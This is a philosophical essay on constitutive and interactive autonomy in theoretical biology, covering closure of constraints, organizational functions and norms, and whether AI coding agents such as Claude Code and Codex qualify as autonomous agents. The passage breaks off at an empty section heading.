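# Constitutive and Interactive Autonomy: When Regulating One's Environment Counts as Agency

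## Self-maintaining systems, agents and AI action loops

In theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology, a system has constitutive autonomy when it produces and maintains the parts and organization that make it what it is. It has interactive autonomy when it controls its exchanges with its environment, such as what it takes in and where it moves. A group of philosophers and biologists, many of them at the University of the Basque Country, hold that agency is interactive autonomy that depends on constitutive autonomy.

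The usual example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how, as the bacterium swims, its metabolism makes the molecules that carry out the metabolism and the membrane around them. Sugar is good for the bacterium, and some other compounds are bad for it, because of how they affect that chemistry. Swimming brings the bacterium to more sugar, which goes into rebuilding the cell that does the swimming.

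An AI agent is a trained model run in a program that repeatedly feeds it observations and carries out the actions it chooses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a coding agent, describes a likely sequence of actions after a programmer types "fix the failing tests." The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If the tests still fail, it uses the new errors in its next attempt.

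Both the bacterium and the AI agent act on their surroundings, receive a result and adjust. But the bacterium makes and repairs itself through its actions, while the AI agent repairs someone's program and leaves its own model unchanged. On one view, this difference doesn't matter for agency, because it is enough that a system controls its exchanges with the world, whoever built it and keeps it running. On the other view, it does matter, because the control belongs to the system only if the system also keeps itself in existence.

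### Three senses of autonomy

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomy" itself, which moral philosophers, engineers and biologists use for different things.

The oldest use of "autonomy" is political. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) recounts how the Greeks applied the word to city-states with the right to govern themselves, and how modern philosophers extended it to persons. A self-governing person acts on desires and values that are in some sense that person's own. Philosophers usually require two kinds of conditions for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency and authenticity. Competency covers capacities like rational thought and self-control, while authenticity often includes the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse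 them. A smoker who cannot quit may be autonomous in general but not with respect to cigarettes. Young children do not yet have autonomy in this sense, and bacteria cannot have it.

Engineers use "autonomy" in a much weaker sense, to mean operation without supervision. European law does too. Under the European Commission's *Recital 12* to the EU AI Act, AI systems can be more or less autonomous, depending on how far they act independently of people and can run without anyone stepping in. The person in charge can often adjust this kind of autonomy. Claude Code users, for example, switch between modes with Shift+Tab. In manual mode, the program asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a second piece of software screens most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Barandiaran and Almendros would rather call such systems automatic, since they complete long chains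 of operations unaided but do not define their own identity or norms.

In the biological sense, an autonomous system maintains its own organization. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined autonomy as "the condition of subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization." The organization is the set of relations among the parts, which can persist while the parts come and go. This definition doesn't require reflection or even a nervous system, so a bacterium qualifies. A delivery robot that goes a month without human help does not qualify, at least if a technician has to replace its wheels when they wear out.

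Etxeberria and Moreno (2007), in *La idea de autonomía en biología*, tried to fit these uses together. They use constitutive autonomy for questions about how an autonomous being comes to exist and develops, and interactive autonomy for its dealings with others and with its surroundings. Interactive autonomy includes both the capacity to act on one's own norms and the right to have others respect that capacity. On this scheme, much of moral philosophy concerns interactive autonomy and presupposes that the autonomous being already exists.

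Under their scheme, being made by humans does not by itself prevent a system from being autonomous. They argue that a genetically modified organism still counts as autonomous in its origin because the laboratory only altered something already alive, within the limits of what it could survive. Moreno and colleagues go further, arguing that if people ever built a truly autonomous system, we might call it alive, and its being artificial would be secondary.

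### Equilibrium and the need for a constant flow

Self-maintenance is nontrivial because things don't generally stay as they are. Some do, but they differ thermodynamically from organisms.

A system is at equilibrium when its temperature has evened out, along with any other differences that could drive net change. Under the second law of thermodynamics, an isolated system moves toward this state, which is also its most disordered. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes two ways ordered things nonetheless persist.

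Rocks, crystals and molecules are conservative structures. Chemical bonds or other forces hold their parts together, and they need no supply of anything to last until something overcomes those forces. According to Barandiaran, the drawback of this stability is that such a structure, left to itself, generates no new internal states and does no work, meaning the organized release of energy that moves or builds something.

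Dissipative structures exist only while energy or matter flows through them. The textbook example is a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Gentle heat conducts upward, but under stronger heating, small fluctuations in the liquid grow until the whole layer organizes into rolling columns called Bénard cells, which carry heat upward faster than conduction did. The pattern helps sustain the motion of the molecules that compose it, but it vanishes when the heat is turned off. A tornado also depends on outside conditions, and it can do nothing to preserve them when the weather changes.

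Organisms are also dissipative systems, although they contain plenty of conservative structure in the form of stable molecules. Their membranes and proteins decay, so a cell has to keep making new ones, which takes raw material and energy. Warming a bacterium does not feed it. Etxeberria and Moreno take from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman the point that a cell needs energy in a usable form, at the right place and time and in the right amount. For that it needs constraints, which are structures such as enzymes that channel a process while staying unchanged by it on that process's timescale. The cell must do work to build constraints, but it also needs constraints to get work out of an energy flow, so it has to keep this cycle going. The mutual dependence among its constraints, called closure of constraints, is central to later accounts of constitutive autonomy.

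This is also why biologists in this tradition do not identify an organism with its material. The atoms in a cell change all the time, while the organization stays. If the organization stopped, the processes that sustain it would run down, a condition these writers call precariousness. (Bacterial spores are an awkward case. They can sit for years with almost no metabolism, and in that state they persist much more like a crystal than like a flame.)

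A candle flame needs a flow, but this is not sufficient for autonomy. After a small puff of air, the flame's temperature recovers and the upward draught that feeds it returns. Moreno and colleagues grant that this is a kind of self-maintenance, but they do not consider the flame autonomous, since it merely reacts to disturbances and cannot act selectively on them.

Barandiaran treats robots as a special kind of conservative structure, organized so that they can channel energy into changes in their environment and dependent on people for their design and continued existence. The same seems true of the computers that run AI agents. An unplugged server does no work, but it stays intact and can be restarted a month later, whereas a growing bacterium can't be switched off and restarted in this way.

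### The parts of an AI agent

We understand how an AI agent works, at least at the level of its parts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the design of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, down to the individual requests between the program and the model.

The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well. To use the model, a computer converts text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), runs them through the weights to produce new tokens one at a time, and converts those back into text. This process doesn't change the weights, however long a coding session lasts, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

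All the task-specific information available to the model is therefore in its context, the text sent with each request. For Codex, this includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and the user's message. Codex then adds each tool request and its result. It resends this whole transcript with every request, mainly so that the server doesn't have to store anything between requests.

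Tools are operations that the model can request, such as running a command, searching the web or updating a written plan. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, executes these operations.

The harness also runs the action loop. It sends the context to the model and checks the response. If the response contains a tool request, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. If the response is a message to the user with no tool request, the loop stops and the user regains control. According to Bolin, a single turn may contain hundreds of tool requests.

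A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a long task may fill it. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length so that the task can continue. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns users that instructions from early in the conversation can be lost. If a single file is so large that it refills the window right after each summary, Claude Code stops after a few attempts and shows an error. Compaction looks more like maintenance than anything else in the loop, since the activity would halt without it, but it preserves a working record rather than the machinery that does the work.

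A new Claude Code session begins without the earlier conversation, but the harness loads two memory files, one with the user's instructions and one with notes the agent saved in earlier sessions (only the first part, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes). Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written notes. The comparison suits the memory files well, but Shelby, unlike a language model, must eat to stay alive.

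The user supplies the goal. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and Codex adds one. The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, which starts a new turn. The model may well choose the intermediate steps, such as which file to open first, but it does so in response to the user's request and the standing instructions OpenAI wrote.

The harness runs on the user's own machine, while the model normally runs on a provider's servers, which the harness reaches over the network. The user pays for the electricity their machine uses, and the server operator pays for what the servers use. Whether the agent's repair succeeds or fails does not affect its electricity supply unless a person decides that it should. This reliance on outside upkeep is one reason Barandiaran and Almendros give for denying that language models are autonomous agents.

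### From autopoiesis to the Basque school

The idea that upkeep matters to agency is much older than these programs. In the early 1970s Maturana and Varela introduced the term autopoiesis for a network of processes that produces the components and boundary that realize the network. Biologists at the time focused mostly on genes and natural selection. Maturana and Varela argued that reproduction and evolution presuppose an individual that already holds together, so biology has to explain the individual first. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, place them among other theorists of biological organization, including Jean Piaget, Robert Rosen and Paul Weiss, and admit that autopoietic theory left thermodynamics and adaptive interaction underdeveloped. Varela (1979), in *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, developed the wider notion of autonomy and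 extended the analysis beyond the cell to the immune and nervous systems.

In San Sebastián, Alvaro Moreno and colleagues adopted the idea of autopoiesis and tried to fix what they saw as its faults. Etxeberria and Moreno argued that it was too abstract for studying the origin of life, and that Kauffman's circle of work and constraints was a better place to start. Moreno and colleagues also objected that the theory treated an organism's actions on its environment as side effects of its self-production, so they separated constitutive from interactive processes to give action a proper role. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, a physicist who took a doctorate under Moreno between 1996 and 2001, according to the group's research centre, IAS-Research, worked on the step from chemistry to biology. Xabier Barandiaran turned to agency, habits and, later, AI. Matteo Mossio, based in Paris, wrote the book-length statement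 of the position with Moreno, *Biological Autonomy* (2015). Researchers who build artificial creatures meanwhile had a similar problem. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, found no agreement in their field on what the word meant and proposed separating behavioral from constitutive autonomy. They observed that people interested in behavior tended to play down the differences between artificial and living agents, while people interested in constitution tended to treat those differences as absolute.

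## Constitutive autonomy as a system's production of its own parts

Maturana and Varela defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production, which is easiest to see in a cell. The cell's chemical reactions make enzymes, which keep the reactions going, and lipids (fatty molecules), which form the membrane that makes the cell a distinct unit.

Constitutive autonomy is more than stability. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady, much as a body regulates its own, but the thermostat doesn't make its sensor or the heater. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, add that a computer's components stay intact when someone takes it apart, while an organism's parts exist only as long as the organism does.

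However, many lifeless processes are also circular. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water evaporating from the lakes forms clouds again. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue that Maturana and Varela never specified what has to depend on what, so it is unclear why a cell should differ in kind from the water cycle. They propose looking for the circularity among constraints.

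### Constraints and what they depend on

Take any process in which A becomes B, written A → B. For Montévil and Mossio, C is a constraint on this process at a time scale τ if two things are true:

1. The process has a different result at τ with C than without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same at τ while the process runs.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and although it binds to the reacting molecules and changes briefly, it returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. The reacting molecules are not constraints, because the reaction uses them up.

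The time scale matters because every part of an organism eventually changes. Blood vessels channel oxygen to the cells and keep their shape while the blood circulates, but they grow and change over longer periods. The heart is a harder case because it seems to give its own energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemical fuel in the muscle cells, and that the heartbeat consumes this fuel. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs the energy and is nearly the same after each beat.

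Because constraints wear out, something has to replace or repair them. Suppose C₁ acts as a constraint at time scale τ₁. It depends on C₂ if C₂, at time scale τ₂, constrains a process that produces the features C₁ needs for its role. For example, ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines) assemble an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. The assembly uses up neither the ribosomes nor the RNA, so both act as constraints on it, and the enzyme depends on both. The dependence is direct if no later process is needed to complete the production.

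A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other. It must also be impossible to split the set into two separately closed sets, since those would be two systems.

The water cycle fails this test. Clouds and rivers turn into each other, but they do not channel each other's production. The slope of the ground and the heat of the sun channel it, and the cycle produces neither. A river does carve its bed, but Mossio and Bich point out that the cycle would exist even if the river didn't do this.

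### A membrane, an enzyme and a transporter

A much simplified cell can illustrate closure with three constraints. One is a transporter, a membrane protein that lets in amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

| Constraint | What it channels | What rebuilds it |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | The movement of molecules, which stay concentrated inside instead of drifting away | New lipids, which the enzyme helps to make |
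| Enzyme | The last step in making lipids | Assembly from amino acids in the space that the membrane encloses |
| Transporter | The entry of amino acids | Assembly from amino acids, then folding into its working shape within the membrane |

The membrane depends directly on the enzyme, which controls the final step of lipid production. The enzyme depends directly on the membrane, which holds the ingredients together while the enzyme forms. The transporter also depends directly on the membrane, where it takes its working shape. It supplies the amino acids for new enzymes, which is an indirect contribution because assembly comes after uptake, but the definition allows this. The membrane and enzyme would make a closed pair by themselves, but the transporter could not be closed alone, so the three count as one system.

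A real cell also needs ribosomes, which would belong to the set because the cell builds them too, but the amino acids would not, since the cell uses them up as material. Closure therefore allows, and in fact requires, a supply of food from the environment.

### How work builds constraints

Assembling proteins and lipids requires work, which requires constraints. Kauffman (2003) proposed that to act on its own behalf, a physical system must replicate itself and be able to perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

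The classic example of a work cycle is the Carnot engine, an idealized machine in which a gas in a cylinder expands when it takes in heat and contracts when it gives off heat. The expanding gas pushes a piston because the cylinder walls block every other direction. Without the walls, the gas would spread in all directions and would not drive the piston.

A cell has to make the parts that harness its energy, whereas an engine does not build its own cylinder. The cell's enzymes break down glucose and use some of the energy released to make ATP, a molecule that carries energy around the cell. ATP then powers the joining of amino acids into proteins, including new copies of those enzymes. A cell that lost these enzymes could starve surrounded by glucose, and it would gradually lose them if it ran out of glucose and other fuels, because it could not replace them as they decayed.

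Mossio and Bich accept this work-constraint cycle but think it is incomplete, because it doesn't describe how the constraints depend on one another. Closure of constraints describes that dependence, and it doesn't include Kauffman's requirement that the system replicate itself. A sterile mule satisfies closure but seems to fail Kauffman's definition, even though its cells divide.

Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, gives two reasons why autopoiesis left out thermodynamics. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, had given Maturana and Varela an interest in abstract patterns that many different materials could realize. They also wanted to distinguish organisms from the whirlpools and convection flows that physicists were then studying, so they emphasized organization over energy. Bich and Arnellos partly defend the older theory, arguing that self-production already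 implies unstable components that transform one another, as molecules do, so not just any material would serve. This seems right, but instability only explains why the parts need replacing. We need the work-constraint cycle to explain how a system can do the work of replacing them.

### A flame, a tornado, a clock and a cell

A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes wax into fuel, and creates the draught that sustains it. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) accepted this as a form of closure but argued that the flame lacks organizational differentiation. A system has organizational differentiation when it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. A flame contains many kinds of molecules, but they all contribute to a single pattern.

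They illustrate the difference with a molecule that only catalyses the production of more molecules like itself. However complicated the molecule is, it makes only one contribution. If some of the molecules start producing a different kind, which forms a membrane and keeps the raw materials concentrated, the system then has two kinds of parts with different jobs. The requirement for parts with different jobs is one of the two main additions to autopoiesis, along with thermodynamics.

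By 2014 Mossio used "closure" more strictly, for mutual dependence among several constraints, and in this sense a flame lacks it. Mossio and Bich leave open whether a flame constrains itself at all. Some theorists, including Mark Bickhard, who based his account of self-maintenance partly on the flame, think it actively maintains the conditions for burning. Others think that outside conditions fully determine what the flame does, and that observers merely project self-determination onto it. Mossio and Bich concede that if the flame does actively maintain those conditions, it has a minimal purpose of its own. This is awkward for an account meant to identify what is distinctive about life. Critics have also objected more broadly that closure is too easily satisfied.

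Tornadoes similarly lack constitutive autonomy. The swirling pattern affects how the air moves, but it does not make air, and a tornado has no set of different structures that rebuild each other. Bich does not count hurricanes and whirlwinds as autonomous because they do not produce their own components and because external conditions largely determine what they do.

A mechanical clock fails for almost the opposite reason. It has many constraints, since its gears direct the energy of a wound spring and are practically unchanged by each turn. It also has a clear division of labour, but no gear makes or repairs another, and the clock would stay intact on a shelf for years after stopping.

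The cell meets the criterion for constitutive autonomy because it makes both the membrane that keeps its molecules concentrated and the DNA that serves as a template for its proteins, which decay quickly. But nobody has checked the closure of a whole cell part by part. Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that biologists usually lack a complete list of an organism's mutually dependent constraints, and they recommend ascribing closure to the largest closed set in whatever description is available. The case for the cell therefore rests on the many dependencies that biologists have worked out and on the fact that cells keep replacing their parts.

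Bich argues that a cell must control when its parts operate as well as produce the right ones. The bacterium *Synechococcus* carries out photosynthesis, which releases oxygen, and also fixes nitrogen with an enzyme that oxygen poisons. Its internal clock times photosynthesis for the day and nitrogen fixation for the night. Running both at once would harm the cell, however well it rebuilt its components. Bich concludes that an account of biological self-maintenance must include regulation as well as closure.

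### Why recovering from a puff of air is not enough

Moreno and colleagues consider the flame's recovery from a puff of air a mere reaction, though it might look like the "active compensation" of disturbances that Maturana and Varela associated with autonomy. They argue that an autonomous system needs an internal subsystem that adjusts the processes of self-maintenance. The flame has only those processes, which settle back to where they were.

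The theorist Howard Pattee would also deny autonomy to the flame, but for a different reason. Moreno and colleagues explain that, in his view, active compensation requires selection among alternatives, however basic. A tree bent by the wind springs back, but it has no alternative, so one state just follows another according to physical law. An autonomous system has internal constraints that can steer its processes in one of several possible directions. Pattee presumably means that cells obey the laws of physics, but that these laws leave several outcomes open and the cell's constraints settle which one occurs.

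The two reasons overlap, since Moreno and colleagues also object that the flame cannot act selectively. But a thermostat can turn a heater on or off, which seems to be enough for selection in Pattee's sense, without contributing anything to making or repairing itself. Selection may be necessary for autonomy, but it can't replace self-production.

### From closure to function and purpose

When biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, they are partly explaining why animals have hearts, and they are also setting a standard that a diseased heart fails to meet. According to the leading philosophical account, pumping is the heart's function because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping, and this evolutionary history supplies both the explanation and the standard. Mossio and colleagues object that this makes a heart's function depend on history, with no necessary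 connection to what the heart does for the animal now.

On their organizational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the organization of a differentiated system and that organization in turn produces and maintains the part. The heart circulates the blood that keeps the body's cells alive, and the body builds and maintains the heart. Oxygen also helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so oxygen is useful but has no function. A part malfunctions when the system still produces it but it no longer contributes adequately, as when a heart is failing.

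A trait can have a function without being indispensable. People can live without sight, but a sighted person relies on working eyes to find food and move around. The account also allows secondary functions, such as the nose's support of eyeglasses. Even the sound of the heartbeat might qualify, because doctors use it in diagnosis, which helps keep the patient and the heart alive. This broad notion of function suggests that what counts as a function depends a lot on how much of the surrounding society one includes in the self-maintaining organization.

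The organizational and evolutionary accounts agree in most cases. They disagree about a trait that selection once favoured but that now does nothing, which has a function only on the evolutionary account. They also disagree about a new trait that helps maintain the organism but has no history of selection, which has a function only on the organizational account.

Mossio and Bich extend the argument from function to purpose. If a system's activity helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence, they argue, then those conditions are its goal. An organism's goal is therefore its own continued existence, whereas a knife's purpose, cutting, is a goal of the people who make and use it. The heart's beating helps to maintain the heart at later times, so no effect has to come before its cause. Maturana and Varela held that autopoietic systems have no goals, but Mossio and Bich reply that giving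 up purpose altogether obscures how organisms differ from other systems.

The step from existence to norms is the most doubtful. An organism must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and Mossio and Bich infer that it is *supposed* to behave in those ways. But a flame must also draw in oxygen to keep burning, and it would be odd to say that a flame that went out had made a mistake.

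## Interactive autonomy and why it is said to depend on constitutive autonomy

A cell must take in the nutrients that closure of constraints requires and get rid of waste. If it can move, it must also find food and avoid poisons. Interactive autonomy is a system's control of these exchanges with its environment.

Moreno and colleagues distinguish constitutive processes from interactive ones. Constitutive processes produce a system's identity and largely determine what the system is. Interactive processes control its exchanges with the environment, and the system needs them to keep that identity. In *Multicellular agency*, Arnellos and Moreno (2015) define constitutive processes more fully as development, which builds an organism, and metabolism, which maintains it. They define interactive processes as actions that an organism triggers in response to conditions it detects, and that change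 those conditions for its benefit. Examples include swimming toward food and secreting a chemical to repel an attacker. Sweating and digestion do not count, because they help the organism without usefully changing its environment.

The two kinds of process can be hard to separate in practice. A plant adapts to its surroundings mostly by growing. It moves resources between roots and shoots to favour the parts that have found water or light, so the same growth both builds the plant and responds to the environment. Arnellos and Moreno therefore find no clear distinction in plants. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) say that in the simplest organisms the distinction is entirely conceptual, because metabolism carries out both the organism's self-construction and its activity in the environment.

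Interactive processes can also become constitutive. For example, the complex cells of animals and plants arose when some simple cells came to live inside others. Exchanges between separate organisms then became part of how a single organism maintains itself.

### Why a cell pumps out sodium

Moreno and colleagues illustrate the relation between constitutive and interactive autonomy with the pumping of ions (charged atoms) across a cell's membrane. The example works best for animal cells.

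An animal cell's membrane lets water through but traps proteins and many smaller molecules inside. Water tends to flow toward the side with more dissolved particles, so it flows into the cell. Kay (2017) explains in *How Cells Can Control Their Size by Pumping Ions* that a protein called the sodium pump counteracts this. Each cycle of the pump moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and uses one ATP molecule, according to *Stability and Robustness of a Generalized Pump-Leak Model for Epithelial Vesicles*. Some sodium leaks back in, but the pump keeps most of it outside, where it balances the molecules trapped inside, so the cell's volume stays steady.

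If the sodium-potassium pump stops, the cell swells. Kay and Blaustein (2019), in *Correction*, plot a simulated cell whose volume grows slowly but without limit once they turn the pump off. Real membranes cannot expand without limit, and *Na+/K+-pump and neurotransmitter membrane receptors* reports that animal cells swell and burst when researchers block their pumps with the drug ouabain.

The pump keeps the cell from bursting, but it also depends on the cell. Ribosomes assemble the pump from amino acids, the membrane holds it in place, and metabolism supplies its ATP. A burst cell can do none of this. Arnellos and Moreno describe this kind of mutual dependence as the "constitutive-interactive closure principle", in which the organism's constitution both depends on its interactions and governs them.

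The pumping example has two limits. First, *Across species* notes that bacteria and plant cells have rigid walls that resist swelling. These walls do much of what an animal cell does by pumping, so a cell can do without a particular interactive process, although a wall cannot supply it with food. Second, pumping mainly changes the inside of the cell, so under Arnellos and Moreno's definition it may not count as an action any more than sweating does. Pumping illustrates the control of exchanges well, but a swimming bacterium is a better example of agency.

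### Which processes are faster

Moreno and colleagues describe constitutive processes as faster and more fundamental than interactive ones. The sodium pump does not fit this description well. Measurements in *A Method to Measure Hydrolytic Activity of Adenosinetriphosphatases (ATPases)* imply that a pump completes about 30 cycles per second. Cells replace their proteins far more slowly. *Energetics of the outer retina II*, which estimates the energy budget of cells in the eye, assumes a protein half-life of three days for one cell type. At the measured rate, a pump would complete nearly eight million cycles in that time. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because the pump measurements come from purified pieces of membrane rather than from retinal cells.

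Arnellos and Moreno themselves say that animals act much faster than they grow and develop, which seems to reverse the earlier claim. The conflict depends partly on which constitutive processes are considered. These range from single metabolic reactions, some of which take less than a thousandth of a second, to the growth of a body over years. Moreno and colleagues were presumably thinking of the reactions.

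Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint suits the pump better because it specifies a time scale. The pump is a fixed structure that channels ions over a fraction of a second, but over several days the cell has to produce it. The pump can depend on the cell's constitution whichever of the two is faster, so the claim that constitutive processes are more fundamental does not require the claim about speed.

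### Whether a robot can have one without the other

Froese and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of autonomy, but they define them differently. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with the environment. A system can have it whether its identity as a single thing comes from its own activity, as in an organism, or from a designer. Constitutive autonomy requires the system to establish its own identity.

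The behavioural sense of autonomy appears in several strands of research. Engineers use the word for unsupervised operation, though some writers stretch it to cover even a remotely controlled Mars rover. Other researchers require an autonomous system to satisfy goals, sometimes defined so loosely that a thermostat qualifies. Still others look for reliable behaviour in real environments, which they can partly measure by how quickly a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance.

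In *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Shirt-Ediss (2016) follows this division. Self-driving cars, learning robots and organisms all have behavioural autonomy, which Shirt-Ediss equates with agency, but only organisms also have constitutive autonomy. Shirt-Ediss cites Froese and colleagues and Moreno and colleagues together as sources for the distinction. The two groups agree about organisms but would describe a robot differently.

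For Froese and colleagues, a robot that interacts flexibly with its surroundings has behavioural autonomy, full stop. It lacks constitutive autonomy, but this is the ordinary condition of a working robot. For Moreno and colleagues, interactive processes have the function of maintaining an identity that the system itself produces. A robot has no such identity to maintain, so its interactions are at most a fragment of autonomy. They complain that biologically inspired robotics has concentrated on this fragment and often neglected its relation to the rest. (They make the reverse complaint about models of self-production, which tend to ignore interaction.)

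This contrast is only partial, because Froese and colleagues also speak of two dimensions of autonomy and look to life as the concept that unites them. They worry that the behavioural criteria are so easy to meet that "autonomy" could become meaningless. They also discuss Randall Beer's work on simulated creatures, in which he takes a creature's existence for granted, sets limits beyond which it would die, and studies only its behaviour within those limits. Froese and colleagues comment that such a creature is constitutively autonomous "by definition only." So they think these models leave something out. But they allow a system to be autonomous in one dimension without the other, whereas Moreno and colleagues hold that autonomy requires both.

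Shirt-Ediss says that robots regulate their interactions to carry out "their own agenda," but also that a machine's function matters only to its designer, since the machine persists whether or not it performs that function. These claims seem to conflict, because if the second is right, it is hard to see how the agenda could be the robot's own, except in a loose sense. This difficulty leads to the main argument that interactive autonomy depends on constitutive autonomy.

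### The dependence argument

Moreno (2017) argues in *¿Qué significa hoy la idea de autonomía para la Biología?* that an autonomous system is necessarily an agent, because it is precarious and can last only by acting in its environment. As with the bacterium swimming toward sugar, the organism's constitution makes the action possible, and the action helps maintain that constitution.

This gives a good reason to think that self-maintaining systems must act. But it does not show that whatever acts must maintain itself. A thermostat controls the heat entering a room, and nothing in Moreno's reasoning about cells explains why this should not count as agency. To exclude the thermostat, one needs a further argument about norms, the standards by which an action succeeds or fails. The pieces of this argument are spread across several authors, but together they run roughly as follows:

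1. A system is an agent only if at least some of the norms for its actions are its own.
2. A norm is a system's own only if failing to meet it bears on the system's continued existence.
3. Only a precarious, self-maintaining organization has its continued existence at stake in what it does.
4. Therefore, a system that regulates its exchanges without such an organization is not an agent, and any norms it serves are someone else's.

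Suppose a delivery robot takes a parcel to the wrong house. The customer is annoyed and the company may have to pay for a replacement, but the robot is unaffected. The delivery was a failure because of what people wanted from the robot. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from its only source of sugar will starve, and this seems a failure even if nobody wanted anything from the bacterium.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, reach a similar conclusion about machines, including AI. They hold that a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it, and they ask whether the AI or its creator would judge the success of the AI's actions. They also argue against machine agency on the grounds that organisms come from earlier organisms and that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, whereas software can run on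 different hardware. The dependence argument doesn't depend on either of these claims, and it would allow an artificial system to be an agent if it really did build and maintain itself.

The argument also has consequences for some living things. A mature human red blood cell runs sodium pumps but has no ribosomes, so it cannot make new pumps during its roughly four-month life. It regulates its exchanges with its surroundings without producing its own parts. A defender of the argument would probably say that the red cell serves the norms of the body that made it, much as the robot serves the norms of its owners.

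Not everyone derives norms so directly from self-maintenance. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, holds that autonomous agency requires an internal goal as well as closure, and thinks that only organisms have so far shown both. If closure does not by itself supply a goal, a self-maintaining system could lack norms of its own. This would not refute the dependence argument, whose conclusion is only that self-maintenance is necessary, but something else would have to explain where the norms come from.

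### What follows from rejecting each premise

Someone who rejects the first premise can say that agency is simply control, and that whose purposes the control serves is a separate question. This fits the behavioural sense of autonomy and the way people ordinarily talk about robots. It also makes the thermostat an agent, unless some other condition excludes it. One could require a certain amount of flexibility, but any particular cutoff would be hard to justify. It seems better to accept that agency comes in degrees and that a thermostat has very little. But then an agent does not differ in kind from a sufficiently flexible tool. Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde avoided this result in 2009 by including norms in their definition of agency.

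Someone who rejects the second premise keeps the idea that agents have norms of their own, but needs another source for them. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda objects that an animal can fail to eat an insect without dying, and discusses a rival account developed by the philosopher Denis Walsh and others. On this account, a goal is an end state that a system tends to reach by adjusting its behaviour to the circumstances. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle turns left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. This pattern makes catching the gazelle the cheetah's goal, whether or not the cheetah would survive a failed hunt.

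But a guided missile also follows its target left or right. Fulda says that the missile's goal is derivative because it comes from the missile's design. This may be correct, but then the pattern of pursuit alone doesn't show whose goal it is. Anyone who rejects the second premise must therefore either explain what else makes a goal belong to a system or accept that missiles have goals of their own. Some researchers look for the source of a system's own goals in nervous systems and habits, which may have norms that aren't tied to survival.

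The third premise is false as it stands. A robot vacuum cleaner that fails to detect a staircase can fall and break, so its existence is at stake in what it does. Its owner may also throw it away for cleaning badly, but defenders can set that case aside because the danger comes from a person's decision. The staircase is harder to answer. Defenders would naturally reply that the vacuum cleaner would last if it stayed where it was, whereas a cell that stopped all its activity would fall apart (dormant spores are again an exception). On this reply, the relevant stakes belong only to systems that must act in order to exist.

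This saves the third premise by narrowing what counts as a stake, but the second premise must then use the same narrow sense, which makes that premise harder to accept. If falling down the stairs would destroy the robot vacuum cleaner, it isn't obvious why avoiding them should be good only for the owner. Defenders need to explain why a norm must come from the need to keep rebuilding oneself rather than from the possibility of being destroyed. Anyone who finds no such explanation convincing can grant the robot at least one norm of its own, to avoid damage, even though it produces none of its parts.

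Accepting all the premises also has a drawback. A self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian has detected something, chosen between braking and continuing, and changed what happens next. Anyone who accepts the argument has to say that the car did not act, or acted only in a derivative sense, on behalf of the people who built it and use it.

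## Three conditions for agency and a definition that meets them

Whether a self-driving car acts when it brakes depends on what an agent is, and computer scientists have often defined agents loosely. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything we can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Other definitions from the 1990s add goals or an agenda. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected in *Defining Agency* (2009) that these definitions use terms like "perceive," "act" and "goal" without explaining them. We would have to know whether the car acts before we could tell whether it is an agent, but whether it acts was the original question.

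Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde began with a description they hoped nobody would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they drew three conditions. The system must be an individual distinct from its environment (individuality), it must be an active source of its interaction with that environment (interactional asymmetry), and it must regulate that interaction according to its own norms (normativity). They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient. Their modest case for sufficiency is that they find it very difficult to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent.

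### Individuality and the observer's boundary

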